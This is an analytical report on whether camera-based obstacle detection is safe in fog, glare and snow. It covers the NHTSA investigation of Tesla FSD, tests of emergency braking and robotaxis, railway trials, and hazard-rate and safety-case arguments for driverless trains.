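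An alert that late is almost useless. If it came two seconds before impact at 100 km/h, a driver who needed 1.5 seconds to react and then braked at 7 m/s² would still hit the obstacle at about 86 km/h. NHTSA has not published the actual intervals between alert and impact.

Tesla's answers also revealed other crashes in similar surroundings, where the driver was alerted late or not at all. In each one, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it, so the car did not brake for it. The detector and the check on the cameras thus failed in the same situation, which is likely when both depend on the same degraded images.

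Tesla had introduced the degradation detection when it began to remove radar from its cars in mid-2021. The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it to NHTSA on 27 June 2024 and started to develop an update to the degradation detection the next day. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, though not necessarily prevented them, and would have made no difference to the other six.

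In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it. The agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, the last step before it either closes an investigation or pushes for a recall, as Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) explains. The number of cars under investigation rose from about 2.4 million to 3.2 million. NHTSA's opening summary of this second stage, also titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), extends the concern to the updated system. It also lists six more recent, possibly related incidents that NHTSA still had to analyse.

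### What Tesla has to disclose

On 2 July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests. Its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) names glare, fog and airborne dust as the conditions of interest. The nine crashes are therefore not a count of fog crashes, since low sun can blind a camera even in clear air.

In the letter, NHTSA defines reduced visibility as conditions that the vehicle cannot clear, and adds in a footnote that wipers may clear "general rain" and headlights may overcome darkness. This is partly reasonable for a car, because by the rain formula given earlier, even heavy rain of 50 mm/h lets through about 70% of the light over the 83 m in which a car stops from 100 km/h. But wipers cannot remove spray from a lorry ahead or reflections on the road. Some crashes in which rain misled the cameras could therefore be left out of the count, depending on how Tesla and NHTSA apply the definition.

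A crash counts if FSD was engaged at any time from 15 seconds before the crash began until it ended. It therefore still counts if the system switched itself off, or the driver took over, shortly before impact. At 100 km/h, a car covers more than 400 m in 15 seconds.

Several of the requests concern figures that are missing from the image benchmarks:

| Subject | What NHTSA requested |
|---|---|
| Range | The greatest distances at which the system detects and classifies objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare, with visibility or fog density where known |
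| Timing | The intervals between the first appearance of the obscuring condition, its recognition, the alert and the system's disengagement |
| Errors | Correct detections, false alarms and misses of the degradation detection, and the cut-off it uses |
| Training data | The number of examples with fog, glare and airborne dust |
| False braking | Changes meant to reduce unnecessary braking in poor visibility, and any increase in missed detections that came with them |
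| Individual crashes | Speed at impact, visibility alerts during the drive, and time between the last alert and the crash |

The range figures would be especially useful, since a detection distance at a stated visibility can be compared with a stopping distance. The public may never see them, because Tesla can ask NHTSA to keep business information confidential.

Other requests concern the driver. In 2024 Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. A driver who is looking away can easily overlook a silent yellow message, so NHTSA asks for any tests that supported the change. It also quotes 15 public statements by Tesla and Elon Musk and asks whether each one implies more capability than the system has. Tesla wrote in one that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". Musk wrote in another that it could operate in all conditions, in reply to a post with a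 video that said FSD struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight.

The request that drew the most attention concerns an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us". NHTSA considers it relevant to changes in the degradation detection and to what Tesla understood about the limits of cameras. The document's contents are not public, but Electrek guesses from the title that it shows radar detecting situations that cameras miss.

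Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. On 6 August the agency extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the 24 requests, according to NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026). The eight include requests for details of individual crashes, tests of the system, driver alerts and measures against false braking. By early December 2026, news reports mentioned neither a recall nor an end to the investigation.

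Tesla says that FSD V15, which reached some customers in November 2026, chooses better speeds in bad weather and needs 25 times fewer critical interventions. Nedelea, in *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto*, points out that Tesla did not state how often such interventions were needed before, or under what conditions. The figure therefore does not show whether V15 needs fewer interventions in fog.

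### Why the crash count gives no crash rate

To judge how dangerous FSD is in poor visibility, NHTSA would need to know how far the cars drove in it. If cars using FSD had covered a billion kilometres in the period, and 1% of that distance was in fog, glare or dust, nine crashes would mean a rate of 0.9 per million kilometres in those conditions. If it was 10%, the rate would be 0.09. NHTSA has asked Tesla for monthly mileage by driving mode and car model, but not by weather, so even a full answer would not show how far the cars drove in poor visibility. To judge the danger fairly, NHTSA would also need the crash rate of human drivers in the same conditions.

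The crash count is probably too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying all relevant crashes uniformly, and the agency believes this may have led to under-reporting. Crash records also omit every case where FSD missed an obstacle and the driver braked in time. They measure the combined failures of the car and the driver, so a fully automatic vehicle with the same perception would have more crashes.

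Even so, nine crashes are enough to show that the failure happens on public roads and what kind of failure it is, which a rate could not show.

### Emergency braking in rain and snow

Millions of ordinary cars have automatic emergency braking, a simpler system that brakes if the driver does not react to an obstacle. Most versions use a camera, a radar or both. In 2021 the American Automobile Association (AAA) tested several cars by driving them towards a stationary dummy car while a nozzle sprayed water over the windscreen. The cars hit the dummy in 17% of the runs at 25 mph (40 km/h) and in 33% at 35 mph (56 km/h).

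A car needs almost twice the braking distance at 35 mph as at 25 mph, so a delay in detection that is harmless at 25 mph can cause a crash at 35 mph.

The water sprayed in the test reproduced drops and films on the glass, but not rain in the air, spray from other vehicles or reflections from a long stretch of wet road. The results are also dated, because carmakers have since replaced the software and often the sensors of those models.

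Official emergency-braking tests avoid rain, snow and fog. Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for new cars in Europe, required dry conditions, no precipitation and visibility of more than 1 km in its tests of the early 2020s. The US standard for automatic emergency braking, which NHTSA issued in 2024, also excludes testing during precipitation or when fog, smoke or ash affects visibility. These limits are reasonable because a fair test needs the same conditions for every car and natural rain always varies, but they mean that a top rating from such a test is no evidence that a car brakes in fog.

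The Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety, in which carmakers and NHTSA pool their data, reported in 2022 that emergency braking combined with a collision warning had roughly halved the number of crashes in which a car hit the vehicle in front. It also found that the systems still worked well in poor weather or light. This is encouraging, though "rain" in a police report can mean anything from drizzle to a cloudburst.

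*Characteristics of rear-end crashes involving passenger vehicles with automatic emergency braking* (Cicchino and Zuby, 2019) compares crashes in which the striking car had emergency braking with crashes in which it did not. The odds that the striking car had the system were about 1.8 times as high on snowy or icy roads as on dry ones.

The system prevents many crashes on dry roads, so a larger share of the remaining ones happen on snow, where it helps less. This does not mean that it causes crashes on snow. If it halves crashes on dry roads, and both groups of cars drive equally often on snow, a ratio of 1.8 means it prevents only about 10% of crashes on snow, since 0.5 × 1.8 = 0.9.

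Much of this loss probably comes from reduced grip rather than the sensors. Suppose a car at 50 km/h detects a stopped vehicle 60 m ahead and starts to brake one second later. On a dry road, with a deceleration of 7 m/s², it stops after 28 m. On ice, with 1 m/s², it would need 110 m, so it hits the vehicle at about 36 km/h even though the camera detected it at the same distance. Crash records rarely contain enough detail to separate poor grip from poor detection.

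### Robotaxis in rain, fog and snow

Robotaxis have no driver to take over, so their operators have to decide in which weather they may run. California's first limits were cautious. In 2021, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles allowed Waymo to operate in rain and light fog, and its competitor Cruise only in light rain and light fog.

By October 2025, Waymo said its cars handled rain, fog, sandstorms and freezing temperatures. It was still validating them for snow through simulation and drives in places such as upstate New York, Michigan's Upper Peninsula and the Sierra Nevada. It also tested them on closed courses, where engineers made the cars lose traction on ice.

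These statements come from Waymo itself, which published no crash or intervention figures by weather type with them. It reported more than 100 million driverless miles but only tens of thousands of miles in snow, and it did not say whether a person sat at the wheel for the snow miles. Human drivers in the US have roughly two police-reported crashes per million miles. At that rate, an average driver would have about 0.1 crashes in 50,000 miles, so driving that far in snow without a crash would be weak evidence of safety.

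Independent evidence is more limited. The crash reports that operators must send to NHTSA include the weather, but Waymo has published its mileage by city, not by weather, so outsiders cannot calculate its crash rate for each type of weather, as in the Tesla case. Most of its driverless miles up to 2025 also came from cities with little snow, such as Phoenix, Los Angeles and San Francisco, so an overall crash rate from these cities cannot be applied to a winter in Detroit or Denver.

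In a well-known incident in April 2023, five Waymo cars stopped in dense fog on a residential street in San Francisco and blocked traffic, the *San Francisco Chronicle* reported. The cars had radar and lidar as well as cameras, but the additional sensors did not keep them in service. They did stop, however, whereas the Tesla drivers received their warnings too late. Stopping on a quiet street does little harm, unlike stopping on a motorway.

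Any such record needs to treat flooded roads and ice separately from poor visibility. A camera may capture floodwater clearly while the software estimates its depth wrongly, and better visibility would not correct that error. Nedelea notes that Tesla lists avoiding deep standing water among the improvements in FSD V15, apart from its claim about speeds in bad weather. Waymo also treats low traction as a separate problem. If an operator reports only "weather-related incidents", outsiders cannot tell whether the cars failed to detect an obstacle, assessed one wrongly or could not stop.

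### Trials on railways

Railways have no comparable crash record, because trains with automatic obstacle detection rarely run in regular service on open lines. The evidence comes from trials, in which the obstacles are almost always staged.

One of the larger test projects was SMART, which ran from 2016 to 2019 with EU funding. Its researchers mounted ordinary cameras, a thermal camera, an image intensifier and a laser scanner on the front of a Serbian freight locomotive. They aimed to detect obstacles up to 1,000 m ahead, by day and by night. In one test the train covered about 120 km at up to 80 km/h. With the braking values used earlier, a train at that speed needs about 400 m to stop, well within the 1,000 m target. Project members acted as obstacles by standing on the track or crossing it. A successor, SMART2, added trackside sensors and a drone, which can see around curves that block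 the view from the train.

An aim of detecting obstacles at 1,000 m is not evidence that a system can do so, least of all in fog. The trials described earlier tested long distances only in clear air and bad weather only at short distances. Kageyama detected people up to 400 m from a stationary truck but did not test in bad weather, while Guo and Rambach's test site with rain and smog machines is only 80 m long. This matters because fog reduces contrast more at longer distances. In fog with a visibility of 200 m, an object 80 m away keeps about 30% of its contrast, while one 400 m away keeps 0.25%. A good result in artificial fog at 80 m therefore cannot be extrapolated to the distances at which a main-line train has to react.

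A stationary truck also avoids the vibration that made Tiedemann's system miss objects on a moving train, and a short test site has none of the curves, bridges and stations of a real line. Deliberately placed obstacles also tend to be easier to detect. For example, a project member standing upright in the middle of the track is easier to detect than a person lying between the rails or a grey rock covered with snow.

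Running more test trains would add few encounters with real obstacles. European Union railways record roughly 1,500 significant accidents a year over about 4 billion train-kilometres, or one per 2.7 million kilometres. A test train covering 500 km a day would take more than 14 years to travel that far. If one kilometre in twenty were in fog and accidents were equally frequent in all weather, the train would take almost 300 years to have one accident in fog. Near misses and harmless objects on the track are much more common, so researchers would learn more by recording those.

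Ordinary running is more useful for measuring false alarms, but short trials give only a rough estimate. A 120 km run at 80 km/h takes an hour and a half. If the system raises no false alarms in that time, the true rate could still be as high as two per hour, with 95% confidence. The run would also have to be repeated in rain and snow to cover those conditions.

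## How much risk is left, and can it be shown to be acceptable?

Railway authorities judge a safety system by its hazard rate, the expected number of dangerous failures per operating hour. For obstacle detection, the dangerous failure is a missed detection. Tests measure what share of obstacles a detector misses, so a safety assessment has to convert that share into a rate:

h = λ · (s₁m₁ + s₂m₂ + …)

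Here λ is the number of obstacles the train meets per hour, each s is the share of operating time in one type of weather, and each m is the probability of missing an obstacle in that weather.

Suppose a train meets one obstacle every 1,000 hours, fog is present 2% of the time, and the detector misses 0.1% of obstacles in clear weather and 30% in fog. The hazard rate is 0.001 × (0.98 × 0.001 + 0.02 × 0.3), or about 7 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which means about one missed obstacle in 16 years of continuous running. Fog accounts for 86% of this rate. Eliminating the misses in clear weather would lower the rate by only 14%, while halving the misses in fog would lower it by 43%.

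λ is the least certain number because railways record collisions but seldom record obstacles that a driver stopped for in time or that left the track by themselves. The frequency can also depend on the weather, since storms bring down trees, in which case each type of weather needs its own λ.

### A risk model for driverless freight trains

Gleirscher and colleagues carried out such a calculation for unstaffed freight trains running on ordinary lines at up to 120 km/h. They set the tolerable hazard rate, the highest rate the assessment accepts, at 10⁻⁷ per hour. This allows one missed obstacle in about 1,100 years of continuous running. The rate corresponds to safety integrity level 3, the second strictest of the four levels that railway standards use. They consider this strict enough because a collision endangers fewer people on a freight train than on a passenger train.

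No single detector comes close to this rate. From published results, they conclude that neither neural networks nor conventional image processing can currently miss fewer than 2% of obstacles, and their main example assumes 4%. Their design therefore combines six channels:

1. Two channels form a module. Each channel has its own camera, processor board, power supply and wiring. One uses a neural network and the other preferably conventional image processing. A voter, a simple program that compares the results, reports an obstacle as soon as either channel does.
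2. The module misses an obstacle only if both channels miss it. If they do so independently, the probability is 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016.
3. Three modules with different software report to a second voter, which brakes the train unless all three agree. The probability that all three miss the obstacle is 0.0016³, or about 4 × 10⁻⁹.
4. The train meets an obstacle or degraded images, for example from dense fog, twice a day. The hazard rate is therefore 2/24 × 0.0016³ = 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, almost 300 times lower than the target.

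For one module, the paper gives a rate of about 6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, although its inputs give 1.3 × 10⁻⁴. This error does not affect the result for three modules. Gleirscher and colleagues conclude that cameras alone can be safe enough for these trains, and that radar and lidar would reduce the risk further. They limit the conclusion to speeds up to 120 km/h because nobody had published reliable failure probabilities for camera systems on faster trains.

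The calculation assumes that every channel misses 4% of obstacles in all weather, that the channels' misses are independent, and that developers have removed all systematic faults from the hardware and the conventional software. It also leaves out false alarms. Any of the six channels can stop the train, so if each raised one false alarm per 100 hours and no two coincided, the train would brake unnecessarily about once every 17 hours.

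### How testers would check the assumptions

A network might fail to detect a whole type of obstacle. To check for this, Gleirscher and colleagues propose dividing the images that the network recognises as obstacles into classes. Two images belong to the same class if one can change gradually into the other without the network's output changing at any point. Testers then draw random images from a large collection of obstacle images until every class has appeared.

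Drawing images at random until every class has appeared is the coupon collector's problem from probability theory. With 100 equally common classes, it takes 519 draws on average. If the network also overlooked another type of obstacle, an image of it would eventually turn up and fit none of the classes. The rarer the type, the more draws the testers need before they can rule it out with a given confidence.

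The result applies only to the mix of images in the collection. If the collection contains hardly any obstacles in fog, the network can pass the test without being able to recognise them. Photographers also tend to leave out images in which nobody can see the obstacle, so the collection may contain none of the most dangerous cases.

To test whether the two channels are independent, software identifies the pixels that decided each channel's answer. A χ² test, a standard check for statistical association, then shows whether the channels tend to rely on the same pixels. If they do, the developers retrain the network or change its structure.

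Relying on different pixels is only indirect evidence that the channels make different errors. One channel might recognise a person by the legs and the other by the outline of the head, but fog obscures both. Counting how often both channels miss the same obstacle in each type of weather would give more direct evidence.

### Why six cameras can fail together

Fog is a common-cause failure, a single event that makes supposedly separate channels fail together. The invented detector from the beginning of this section misses 0.1% of obstacles in clear weather, 30% in fog and 0.7% on average. The table compares two ways of calculating how often several channels with these miss rates all miss the same obstacle. The middle column multiplies the average miss rates. The right-hand column calculates each type of weather separately, but still assumes that the channels fail independently within each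 type.

| Channels | Independent overall | Independent within each type of weather |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 2 | 0.005% | 0.18% |
| 6 | 0.00000000001% | 0.0015% |

The true probability that two channels both miss an obstacle is about 37 times the product of their average miss probabilities. For six channels, it is more than 100 million times the product. This is because a miss by one channel is a strong sign of fog. Once one channel has missed an obstacle, the probability of fog rises from 2% to 86%, and the probability that a second channel also misses it rises from 0.7% to 26%.

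If an obstacle occurs twice a day, as in the freight train model, six such channels would have a hazard rate of 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, 12 times the target. A model that uses one average miss rate for all weather cannot show this.

Better training in fog helps a system with several channels more than it helps a single detector. If training cuts the miss rate in fog from 30% to 15%, the share of obstacles that two channels together miss falls from about 0.18% to 0.045%, a fourfold improvement. With six channels, the improvement is 64-fold.

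This holds only if the channels miss different obstacles in fog. Suppose the fog hides 30% of obstacles and every channel detects the rest. All six cameras miss the same 30%, so the extra five add nothing in fog. The hazard rate would be 5 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, 5,000 times the target, and training could not lower it because the images contain no information about the hidden obstacles. Real fog lies between these two cases, and at long distances it is closer to the worse one.

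### Can the cameras detect the fog themselves?

Gleirscher and colleagues acknowledge that fog, snow and sandstorms are an unavoidable common cause of failure in their design, but argue that the sensors can detect these conditions. In fog, successive images would look identical and show no recognisable shapes, while snow or a sandstorm would look like white noise. They expect at least one of the two channels in a module to detect this and raise a fault, after which the train makes an emergency stop. The channels then have to be independent only the rest of the time.

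This is reasonable in principle, but safety then depends mostly on the degradation detection. In the invented example, the degradation detection would have to catch at least 92% of the dangerous fog if the six channels miss different obstacles, and at least 99.98% if the fog hides the same obstacles from all of them. The checks can also fail together, and they can fail along with the detectors, as in the Tesla crashes.

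A check for images without shapes would also miss much of the fog that matters to a train. When visibility is 500 m, the object from the earlier contrast table still stands out clearly at 100 m, so the image contains plenty of shapes, but the same object is practically invisible at the stopping distance of 860 m. The check has to compare the measured visibility with the train's stopping distance.

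Emergency stops also cause long delays. If there is fog 2% of the time, a train in continuous service would stand still for about 175 hours a year. Slowing down to match the visibility would avoid most of these stops. Cameras alone are therefore plausibly sufficient only if the train measures visibility very reliably and its operator accepts long delays in fog.

### How many hours a test would take

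If a system has a hazard rate h, its probability of running for T hours without a dangerous failure is exp(−hT). This falls to 5% when hT reaches ln 20, or about 3. After T hours without one, testers can therefore rule out rates above about 3/T with 95% confidence, which statisticians call the rule of three.

To demonstrate a rate of 10⁻⁷ missed obstacles per hour, a railway would need 30 million operating hours without a miss. A fleet of 1,000 trains, each running 5,000 hours a year, would take six years to accumulate them. A single miss in that time would raise the requirement to about 47 million hours.

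The 30 million hours would be enough if the target applied to the average over all weather. But if fog lasts 2% of the time, they include only 600,000 hours of fog, which can rule out only rates above 5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour in fog, 50 times the target. To show that the risk in fog is below 10⁻⁷ per hour, the fleet would have to run for 1.5 billion hours. A more realistic test of one million hours would include 20,000 hours of fog and could rule out only rates above 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ per hour in fog.

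A record without reported failures may contain misses that nobody noticed. The system may miss a branch that the train pushes aside or a person who leaves the track just in time, and neither miss would appear in the accident statistics. To find such misses, someone has to review the recordings or compare them with data from another sensor.

Staging obstacles provides evidence faster than waiting for real ones. At two obstacles a day, the target of 10⁻⁷ per hour allows the complete system to miss about 1.2 obstacles in a million. Confirming this directly would take 2.5 million staged obstacles without a miss. Confirming that one channel misses no more than 4% takes 75, or 450 for all six channels. This reduction depends entirely on the assumption that the channels' errors are independent.

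Whether two channels' errors are independent is easiest to test in fog, where it matters most. If each channel misses 30% of 1,000 obstacles in fog and the errors are independent, both should miss the same obstacle about 90 times, give or take 18. If the fog hides the same obstacles from both channels, they will miss the same 300. A few hundred staged obstacles in real fog would be enough to show the difference. In clear weather, where each channel misses only 0.1%, independent errors would produce one joint miss in a million obstacles.

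Software updates make it harder to build up evidence, because each new version of a neural network can make different errors. Conventional railway software normally changes only every few months or years. But Zeller, Waschulzik and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a safe MLOps Process for the Continuous Development and Safety Assurance*, expect networks to need updates throughout the life of a train, for example when its surroundings change. They propose testing new software first in "shadow mode", in which it processes live sensor data but does not control the train. Developers could keep recordings of this data and test every later version on the same foggy scenes.

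### The safe.trAIn safety case

Operating hours alone cannot provide enough evidence before approval, so developers also need a safety case, a structured argument that links each safety claim to evidence. The safe.trAIn project, whose partners include Siemens and Fraunhofer IKS, built one for its driverless regional train. The project set its target of a 1% failure probability per obstacle rather than per hour, because regional trains rarely meet obstacles.

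The two kinds of target can differ greatly. If a train met an obstacle twice a day, as in the freight model, missing 1% of obstacles would produce a hazard rate of 8 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, more than 8,000 times the freight target. The two targets would be equivalent if the train met one obstacle every 100,000 hours, or about 11 years of continuous running. Anyone who compares them therefore needs to know how often trains meet obstacles.

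The project's argument combines controlled development processes, redundant detectors, expert checks of why the software reaches its decisions, tests with real and simulated data, and monitoring during operation. One detector finds people and large objects in the camera image with a neural network. Two others search lidar data, one with a neural network and one without. These differences protect well against programming errors and gaps in the training data, but less well against fog, which weakens both cameras and lidar. The published design has no radar.

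The safety case also covers 22 weaknesses typical of AI systems, such as wrong labels, unsuitable data and lack of robustness. The developers break each weakness down into goals that fit the train, and then into requirements that can be tested as pass or fail. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates the method on the track detector, a segmentation network.

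For robustness, they list the difficult conditions within the train's operating limits, including bad weather, poor light, drops or dust on the lens, sensor noise and partly hidden objects. They then require

P(Dᵢ) ≥ vᵢ for every condition i

where P is the detector's score, Dᵢ a set of test images for the condition and vᵢ the lowest acceptable score. Experts set each vᵢ according to how likely and how dangerous the condition is. Since they know that no such list can be complete, they also search for unlisted conditions in which the detector fails.

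Separate thresholds for fog and clear weather are clearly better than a single average, because good results on sunny days cannot then compensate for poor ones in fog. Hunter, McDermid and Burton (2024), in *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems*, warn that purely statistical measures can overlook rare situations in which a system performs consistently poorly.

However, the suggested score is the average overlap between the predicted and the true track area, which depends mostly on nearby track. For the example train camera, mounted 3 m above straight track with the horizon in the middle of the image, track beyond 200 m makes up only about 0.6% of the track's pixels. A detector that missed all of it in fog would score almost the same. The thresholds should therefore also depend on distance.

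The test images are a further weakness, because Schnitzer and colleagues propose simulating scarce conditions by altering real images, and must then show that the altered images are realistic enough. They suggest comparing the detector's scores and the network's internal activity on real and altered images, and setting a limit on how far each may differ.

Zeller and Schnitzer report that the project could not show that it had closed this gap between artificial and real data. It also did not apply the available methods for detecting gradual changes in the data during operation. The argument for safety in bad weather therefore depends on simulated images that the project could not show to be realistic. Schnitzer and colleagues do not claim that their measurements would be sufficient, and they present the case as an illustration of the method.

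### What the standards require

No current standard states how many obstacles a system may miss at a given visibility. The table summarises what the most relevant ones require.

| Standard | Scope | Relevance to bad weather |
|---|---|---|
| EN 50126 and EN 50129 | Railway systems and safety electronics | Require a hazard analysis and a safety case for the intended operating conditions, but have no rules for trained networks |
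| EN 50716 | Railway software, successor to EN 50128 | Describes the difficulties of AI in general terms in an annex |
| ISO 21448 | Road vehicles | Requires developers to look for conditions, such as fog, in which a system without any fault becomes dangerous |
| UL 4600 | Autonomous products of all kinds | Requires a safety case that covers the operating limits, including weather |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI in road vehicles | Sets out how to choose data, analyse risks and test, but gives no minimum performance |

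ISO 21448 best describes the fog problem, which is that a camera can work exactly as its manufacturer intended and still fail to show an obstacle. Traditional railway standards concentrate on faults such as a broken wire or a programming error, so a system can pass all their checks for these faults and still be dangerous in fog.

EN 50129 is also a problem for the six-channel design. According to Gleirscher and colleagues, redundancy counts under the standard as protection against random hardware faults, but not against errors a network has learned. They therefore consider the EN standards insufficient for certifying such a system and propose using UL 4600 as well. UL 4600 leaves the choice of methods and targets largely to the developer, so an independent assessor would still have to decide whether the argument about fog is convincing.

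Rail researchers are now trying to define operating limits more precisely. *Definition von ATO-Betriebsbereichen als Grundlage von Testszenarien* (2026) includes weather in these limits and bases test scenarios on them. Europe's Rail's *D8.3 Safety analysis for ATO functions* (2026) derives safety requirements for automated trains and lists the points still open. Its safety experts did not know whether anyone had planned the time and staff to build their requirements into the system specification.

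### Is a human driver the right standard?

European law offers an alternative to a fixed hazard rate. In *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains*, Tagiew and Balaji (2025) explain that Regulation 402/2013 allows a railway to show that a risk is acceptable by following established codes of practice, comparing the system with a similar one that has proved safe, or estimating the risk explicitly. They argue that a human driver can serve as the similar system if the comparison covers similar functions, operations and environmental conditions. A comparison for fog would therefore need data on how well drivers perform in fog.

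Such data are scarce. Tagiew and Balaji collected the distances at which people noticed objects on tracks in earlier studies:

| Object | By day | At night |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 240 m | Less than 60 m |
| Person in a safety jacket | 400 m | Less than 60 m |
| Car | 300 m | Less than 60 m |
| Area of 2 m² with 30% contrast | More than 750 m | 180 m |
| Area of 2 m² with 8% contrast | 500 m | Less than 60 m |

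They also published 711 new measurements from 43 qualified drivers in two simulators. Orange or brown cubes appeared about 800 m ahead, and the drivers sounded the horn when they noticed them. The experiments varied speed, cube size, contrast and the train protection system, but not the weather. The cleaned data also do not show how many cubes the drivers missed, so they cannot be used to compare miss rates.

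Even by day, a driver who notices a person at 240 m can stop in time only if the train is travelling at about 61 km/h or less, given the braking values used earlier. In *Analysing Railway Accidents*, Lahneche, Haag and colleagues (2024) used accident records to estimate how often drivers prevent a collision. They assumed that drivers can never stop in time at night or in curves, because obstacles that caused no accident rarely appear in the records. Under this assumption, the accident rate in those conditions equals the rate at which obstacles occur.

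Straight track in daylight made up 41.6% of train running but only 33.7% of the 611 accidents that they could use. If obstacles are equally common everywhere, the share of collisions that drivers avoid in good visibility is

1 − (33.7/41.6) / (66.3/58.4) ≈ 28%

The 95% confidence interval runs from 16 to 40%. Over all conditions, drivers avoid about 12%. These figures are probably too low, because the study treats every curve with a radius below 10 km as blind, although drivers can often see several hundred metres ahead in such gentle curves. It also does not separate fog from clear air, so foggy days on straight track count as good visibility.

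These results do not necessarily contradict safe.trAIn's 1% target, although the project derived it from the aim of being "overall as good as" a driver. A driver may notice nearly every obstacle and still hit most of them because the train cannot stop in time. A detector that recognises 99% of obstacles can also recognise them too late for the train to stop, so a comparison with drivers has to include the distance at which each recognises the obstacle.

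The target of 10⁻⁷ per hour appears to be much stricter than current practice. At an average speed of 80 km/h, the European accident figures given earlier correspond to about 3 × 10⁻⁵ significant accidents per hour. Many of these accidents are unavoidable because a person steps in front of the train at the last moment. But if earlier detection could have prevented even one in a hundred, the rate of preventable accidents with human drivers would still be three times the target.

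In fog, a camera system can easily match a driver, but doing so is little evidence that it is safe. At a visibility of 200 m, a train at 120 km/h that starts braking two seconds after a large, dark obstacle comes into view would still hit it at about 109 km/h. In these conditions, a driver would prevent hardly any more collisions than a camera system that detected nothing.

In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) see a general problem with arguments that a system is "no worse than baseline", because the baseline may never have been formally certified as safe. Comparing averages can also hide that a system does worse than drivers in fog. Suppose drivers avoid 28% of collisions in clear air and 5% in fog, while a system avoids 30% in clear air and none in fog. If there is fog 2% of the time, the system avoids 29.4% of collisions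 overall and drivers avoid 27.5%. A weakness in shared software can also affect every train in the same fog, whereas a driver's lapse affects only one.

An absolute target avoids these problems, but it can make the railway less useful. If trains had to slow down in fog until they could stop for any obstacle, some passengers would travel by car instead, which is far more dangerous. Passengers would face longer journeys or the added risk of driving in order to protect people on the track, many of whom are there illegally.

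Comparison with a human driver is most useful as a minimum requirement, applied separately to each range of visibility. In clear air by day, a system must perform well to match a driver, and simulator and field tests can supply the figures. In dense fog, matching a driver requires almost nothing, so authorities would also need an absolute limit on risk there, weighed against the disadvantages of slower trains. They can then convert that limit into a maximum speed for each visibility and test whether the train keeps to it, which takes far fewer hours than waiting for rare collisions.
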